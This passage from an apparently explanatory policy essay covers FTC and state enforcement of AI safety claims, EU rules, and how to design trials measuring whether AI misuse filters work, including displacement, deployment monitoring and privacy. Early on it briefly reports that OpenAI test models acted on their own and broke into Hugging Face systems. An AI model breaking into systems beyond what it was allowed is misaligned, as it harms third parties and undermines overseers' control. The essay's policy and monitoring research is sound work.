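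In August 2025, the FTC finalized its order against Workado, which bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. The proposed order required the evidence to be both sufficient and timely, and required Workado to post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. For AI safeguards, timeliness may be harder to meet than sufficiency, because a red-team result describes the filter only as it was on the day of the test.

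All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much evidence would have been enough. The penalties were also light. Ferguson noted that since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC can't obtain money for past violations through the kind of lawsuit it brought against Evolv. IntelliVision and Workado face fines of up to roughly $50,000 per violation, but only if they break their orders. A company that expects large profits from an exaggerated claim may accept that risk.

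### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, and the inquiry became public on September 30. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into systems at Hugging Face. On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

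CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC has confirmed it is looking for possible consumer protection violations but declined to say more. The agency has not publicly identified any claim it considers deceptive. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it will compare what the companies told customers with what their records show. But the incidents that prompted much of the concern involved models acting on their own during testing, so the inquiry may not cover claims about how well safeguards stop human misuse.

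The FTC's probe also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The FTC has not explained its interest in METR, but an evaluator's relationship with the companies it tests would be an obvious subject for questions after the Evolv case.

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The October demand is the latest step on public record, and investigations of this kind can end without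 a lawsuit.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of misleading users about the safety of ChatGPT, including its safety for children (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These suits concern harm to the chatbot's users, not harm that users do to others. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*).

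### What the frontier AI laws add

Newer laws apply specifically to developers of the most capable models. The table compares them with the FTC's rule.

| Rule | Main duty | Must the company show less real misuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC substantiation rule | Have evidence before making an objective claim | Only if it claims a reduction |
| California, SB 53 | Describe safeguards and risk assessments, and don't mislead | No |
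| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | No |
| EU code of practice | Test safeguards, and monitor models after release | No, but it must look for signs of misuse |
| EU nudification ban | Keep banned systems off the market | No, the rule concerns what a system produces |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarize their assessments when they release a new model. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model or about how the developer manages it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

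SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrower than the FTC's rule. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and it doesn't penalize a true statement for lacking evidence. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an exaggerated claim about preventing romance scams would fall outside the ban.

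New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published framework. The penalty for false statements or missing reports rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this provision and brought the law closer to California's.

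The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more evidence. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories commit to safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and to testing whether people could get around them. They also commit to gathering information after release from sources such as users, incident reports and outside researchers. This is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's studies after a drug goes on sale. But the code doesn't require a comparator, so the monitoring need not show whether a safeguard reduced misuse.

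The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps is closer to a rule on outcomes. It has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company can't comply just by publishing a careful description of its filter. Regulators can check what the system produces by asking it for such images, as Reuters did with Grok. But even if an app passes this test, its users may have moved to another app.

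None of these rules requires a company to measure whether its safeguards reduce misuse. The FTC's rule comes closest, but a company can avoid it by claiming only that its safeguards are strong or create friction, which is roughly what the leading companies do.

### Approval before the claim

Under drug law, the FDA reviews the evidence and approves the words on a label before the company can use them, and it can later order more studies and revise the label. The FTC usually acts after customers have relied on a claim, as the schools had with Evolv. A company under an FTC order can comply by making no more claims, without testing its product again.

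In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that a new agency should regulate certain algorithms like drugs, keeping them off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for less extensive regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals would give outsiders much better evidence about safeguards, but they concern what companies build and release, and would not require anyone to approve the wording of a safety claim.

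David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Ferguson had made a similar charge in September, saying that AI companies were trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. He has also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, so he does not object to safety requirements as such.

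The history of OxyContin gives the capture argument some support. A 2013 FDA ruling kept generic copies of the old tablet off the market, and Purdue's Canadian affiliate later promoted a mandate for deterrent features as generics arrived. But a proposal that serves a company's interests can still be a good idea. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California did for many of the duties in SB 53.

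A more serious problem with prior approval is that it is slow. Anthropic can retrain a filter soon after someone finds a jailbreak, and a rule that made it wait for approval would leave the weakness open for longer. The FDA took years to judge even a tablet that never changed. Prior approval also does not guarantee accuracy, since the FDA approved the untested sentence about abuse on OxyContin's 1995 label.

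Both problems are smaller if the regulator approves only claims about a safeguard, not the safeguard itself. Oxecta, an oxycodone tablet designed to deter abuse, went on sale without any statement that it deterred abuse. An AI company could likewise release and update its safeguards without approval, but would need approval to advertise that they had reduced misuse. A small developer would face no extra cost unless it wanted to make that claim.

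## How to measure whether an AI safeguard reduces misuse

AI has no standard study design that a regulator could require as evidence that a safeguard reduces misuse. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that methods for monitoring AI systems in public use are still immature, and that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies.

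The FDA's advice on studies after a drug's launch is a reasonable starting point. It asks companies to state which routes of abuse they will study, justify the baseline period and check self-reported measures before the study begins. At least one study should cover a high-risk group, such as people already known to abuse drugs.

### A trial of a scam filter

Suppose a company wants to claim that a new filter reduces the use of its chatbot for fraud. The table adapts the FDA's advice to this case.

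| Part of the study | In the scam-filter trial | Error it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome fixed in advance | Accounts that get substantial help with fraud | Picking the most flattering result afterwards |
| Baseline | Six months of graded conversations before the filter | Starting from an unusually bad month |
| Staged introduction | Each month, a lottery picks the next countries to get the filter | Crediting the filter with a general trend |
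| Unchanged comparator | A kind of misuse that the filter ignores, such as harassment | Mistaking a change in users for an effect of the filter |
| Independent graders | Outside fraud experts read a sample of conversations | Missing whatever the company's own tools miss |
| Several denominators | Successes per conversation, per active account and in total | Letting growth in harmless use hide misuse |
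| Outside data | Fraud reports, interviews, other companies' records | Counting people who moved elsewhere as people who stopped |

Blocked requests and banned accounts would be poor measures of misuse because the filter itself changes both numbers. The company should name its main comparison before it sees any data, since rough estimates of OxyContin's effect ranged from 9 to 59 percent depending on the comparison drug.

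Randomly assigning a filter to accounts would be simpler than assigning it to countries, but it can exaggerate the filter's effect because people can open new accounts. Suppose half of all accounts get the filter. Without it, 100 people in each half would get help with fraud. The filter stops 40 people in its half, but 20 of them open new accounts that land in the unfiltered half and get help there. The company then counts 60 successes with the filter and 120 without it, which looks like a 50 percent reduction. Once every account has the filter, opening a new account no longer helps, and the reduction is only 40 percent. Assigning the filter by country makes it harder to avoid, though some people will still disguise their location, and the result is less precise if there are few countries.

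Graders need to read some conversations that no filter flagged. For example, suppose a screening tool, separate from the filter being tested, flags 10,000 of a million conversations as possible fraud. Graders read 1,000 of those and find 200 real cases, then read 10,000 of the other 990,000 and find 2. That scales up to about 2,000 flagged cases and 198 unflagged ones. The unflagged estimate is very imprecise, but without it the study would count only fraud that the tool can detect. Graders should also judge each request before they see the answer, because a refusal would reveal that the conversation had gone through the filter being tested.

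### When blocked users move to another model

Even a perfect count on one product would miss people who moved to another. In a second invented example, 1,000 people try to use a model for fraud, and 100 of them succeed without a filter. A new filter stops 950 people, and 5 of the remaining 50 succeed, so the number who succeed on the product falls by 95 percent.

Suppose 570 of the 950 blocked people move to another model, where 7 percent of them succeed. That adds about 40 successes, bringing the total to 45, so successes have fallen by only 55 percent. The next table shows the result for different shares of blocked people who move.

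| Share of blocked people who move | Successes on the product | Successes elsewhere | Total | Fall on the product | Fall in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 5 | 20 | 25 | 95% | 75% |
| 60% | 5 | 40 | 45 | 95% | 55% |
| 90% | 5 | 60 | 65 | 95% | 35% |

The company's own records would look the same in every row. In general, the total is

successes after = *s* + *b* × *m* × *q*,

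where *s* is the number who succeed despite the filter, *b* the number it blocks, *m* the share of those who move and *q* their success rate on the other model. If all 950 moved to a model where 10 percent succeed, the total would be 100 again and the filter would have prevented nothing. If 80 percent moved to a more helpful model where 15 percent succeed, the total would rise to 119. This would be the AI version of the switch from OxyContin to heroin.

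The formula assumes nobody succeeds without AI. In the 60 percent case, if 2 percent of the 380 people who didn't move succeeded with a search engine, that would add about 8 successes.

*q* is easier to estimate than *m*, because researchers can run an uplift trial on the models that blocked people are likely to use. To estimate *m*, they must find out what people did after the filter blocked them. They could recruit people who already use chatbots for fraud and interview them before and after the filter is introduced, as Australian researchers did with people who tampered with opioid tablets. Companies could also check how many blocked accounts share a phone number or payment card with a new account at a competitor. That count would be a minimum, since careful criminals use new numbers and cards.

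Total harm is even harder for outsiders to count. They could count Grok's images because those appeared publicly on X, but fraud victims rarely know whether the scammer used AI.

### OpenAI's test of its own forecasts

No AI company appears to have published a trial like the one above. The closest study is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including disallowed content and deceiving the user. After the release, the researchers graded real traffic using the same instructions and compared the rates with their forecasts.

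They could also check OpenAI's usual pre-release test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows its results for one category, "violent wrongdoing".

| New model | Unsafe answers on difficult prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, after GPT-5 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2, after GPT-5.1 | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 |
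| GPT-5.4, after GPT-5.2 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |

The test got the direction wrong in all three comparisons. This was its worst category apart from extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer on the test, so it made no prediction. Across all nine categories of disallowed content, the test got the direction right in 16 of 27 comparisons, while the simulation got it right in 20. A better score on difficult prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will give fewer harmful answers in ordinary use. The prompts may still be useful for measuring how well a model resists a determined attacker.

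The study also shows why a company should register its plans. The researchers registered their hypotheses, forecasts and statistical tests before they saw the results for GPT-5.4. The data did not support their main hypothesis, which was that the simulation would forecast better than assuming no change from the previous model. After seeing the results, they also found two errors in the registered figures. Because the original plan was public, they had to report both corrections, and each one made the simulation look worse.

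A before-and-after comparison would have been risky here because rates of misbehavior often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. A company that switched on a filter and compared the month before with the month after could easily mistake such drift for an effect of the filter, so the trial needs a comparison group that doesn't have the filter yet.

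OpenAI's rates can also be used to estimate how large a trial would have to be. GPT-5.4 gave answers classed as "non-violent wrongdoing", which plausibly includes fraud, in 11.4 of every 100,000 cases. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 410,000 graded answers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate, and about 3.1 million per group to detect a fall of a fifth. It would need more if a few accounts produced most of the bad answers, or if the lottery assigned whole countries together. A trial large enough to detect a halving is feasible, since Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, but at that scale a model has to do most of the grading and human experts can only check a sample.

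But the study measured what models wrote, not what people achieved with it. It also excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions probably caused it to miss careful criminals.

### Access for outside researchers

Independent graders need a way to study conversations without exposing the people who wrote them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this. A model summarizes each conversation without private details, the tool groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group. On about 19,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent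 for guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has helped Anthropic find misuse, including a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed. Anthropic also used Clio to find topics on which its filters flagged too much or too little. A safeguard trial needs similar information.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. According to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. METR studied programmers' productivity by comparing conversations from the weeks before and after a model release, using a sample of about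 250,000. The same arrangement would work for studying a filter.

Some of the tool's privacy protections would hinder a misuse study. It drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so rare misuse could disappear from the results. Each study draws a separate random sample, and researchers never see individual conversations, so they can't track whether a blocked person tries again. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that the tool's descriptions can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong with nearly all of them. A question about misuse would need a "none" option, and experts would have to check some of the answers against the conversations.

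Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggested that governments collect counts of declined requests and closed accounts to measure the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work. They recognized that this could reward companies for looking less hard for misuse. Having outsiders grade random samples would reduce that incentive, because a company could no longer improve its figures by detecting less.

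The EU has gone furthest toward requiring access. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data, but apply to ChatGPT's search function. It is too early to know whether researchers can use these duties to study a scam filter.

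### Catastrophes too rare to count

Counting cases can't establish whether a safeguard has reduced the misuse companies worry about most, such as an attack with an engineered virus, because that misuse may never have happened. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably miss. By the earlier formula, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 470 million conversations per group.

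Researchers can study common misuse instead of rare misuse, or oversample suspicious conversations and correct for it afterwards. Both help with fraud, harassment and routine hacking. In biology, they could count how often people get answers that experts consider a real step toward a weapon, which will happen more often than an attack.

A result for fraud doesn't carry over to bioweapons, because someone willing to spend a year on a weapon may respond to a filter differently from someone writing scam emails. A company with a good fraud trial could claim that its safeguard reduces fraud, but for bioweapons it would still have to rely on red-teaming, human trials and the kind of risk calculation that Clymer and colleagues proposed. The FDA similarly limits abuse-deterrence claims on opioid labels to specific routes of abuse.

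### Leaving some users without the filter

A trial that leaves some users without the filter could allow a crime that the filter would have stopped. For dangerous biology, that risk is reason enough not to run the trial. The case against a trial is weaker for fraud, because nobody yet knows whether a new filter prevents more harm than it causes by refusing legitimate requests, including those from people who fight fraud.

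Often the company can compare a new safeguard with the old one, so that every user has some protection. The FDA expects makers of new abuse-deterrent tablets to compare them with an approved one where one exists. This comparison shows how much better the new safeguard is than the old one, but not how much misuse either prevents compared with no safeguard.

Companies can also run trials when they change their filters for other reasons. Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards in August 2026 because they were catching too many harmless requests. It could have made the change in stages, in a random order. Since it had already decided that the change was safe, the trial would have exposed people only to risks that Anthropic had already accepted.

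A third option is to have the unfiltered model answer requests that the filter blocked. The model runs on the company's servers, and its answers go only to experts for grading, never to users. The experts can then estimate how much dangerous help the filter withheld from real users, which a red team can't do. They can't learn what those users did next, so this method measures the filter's effect on the product's output but can't show whether users substituted another source.

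### Privacy and publication

Reading people's conversations to look for crimes is intrusive, and removing names may not be enough to protect their privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the disease in up to 65 percent of cases. An attacker would have to add conversations to the data, which Anthropic considers impractical on the real system. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had also audited the data from the 2026 pilot and failed to identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that only a formal mathematical guarantee would be enough.

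A safeguard trial could offer a formal privacy guarantee more easily than Clio can, because a trial needs to publish only a few counts. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to Clio because it publishes descriptions in words. Researchers running a trial could use differential privacy, which adds a small random number to each count so that nobody can tell whether it includes a particular person. In a trial of the size calculated above, the unfiltered group would have about 47 harmful answers. If each person counted at most once, a common privacy setting would typically change that count by one or two, much less than the chance variation already in it.

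This protects users' privacy from readers of the results, but not from the graders. Asking users for permission would solve that problem, but people who plan fraud would refuse, so the sample would miss them. A workable compromise might be to have a few vetted graders work on the company's systems and see only the randomly sampled conversations.

Publishing the results could also help attackers by showing them which company's filter is weakest or which methods still work. Revealing the weakest filter is hard to avoid if readers are to learn anything, although attackers can already test filters for themselves. A company can avoid revealing which methods work by describing its tests in general terms, as opioid labels do. Anthropic did something similar in its pilot, sharing most of what the outside groups' studies revealed about misuse but withholding descriptions of how people got around its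 safeguards. These made up less than 5 percent of the conversations in each study.

A regulator or auditor would still need the full details.

### Where pills and models differ

Purdue could not watch anyone crush a tablet, whereas an AI company can see what a blocked person tries next, until that person leaves its service. Stein and colleagues point out that if the person then runs an open model on a private computer, there may be nobody to collect data from at scale.

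A company can change a filter every day, so a year-long trial could describe a version no longer in use. For less dangerous kinds of misuse, the company could keep a small random group of users on the previous version after each update and publish a running estimate of the update's effect on misuse. This would be cheaper than running separate trials, and the company could respond to a bad result within days.

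Bans complicate a randomized test of a filter. If a company bans the most persistent scammers in the filtered group, the people who remain will look better behaved than those in the other group. Researchers should therefore count everyone in the group they were first randomly assigned to, including anyone who can be traced returning under a new name.

The share of people who switch also can't be carried over from drugs to AI. About a third of the OxyContin users in one treatment survey had replaced it with other drugs, but many of them were dependent on opioids and faced withdrawal if they stopped. People blocked from misusing a chatbot don't face withdrawal, which suggests that more of them would give up. But they can also switch more easily, since opening another company's website takes a minute and carries much less risk than buying heroin.

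Opioid abuse and AI misuse may differ most in how the harm is distributed. Opioid abuse killed people one at a time, but often enough for researchers to compare death rates between states. Harm from AI-assisted fraud could also be spread across many cases, but in biology one successful misuse might cause more harm than all the others combined. A safeguard that prevented 95 percent of successful misuse would still leave most of the harm if it missed that case.
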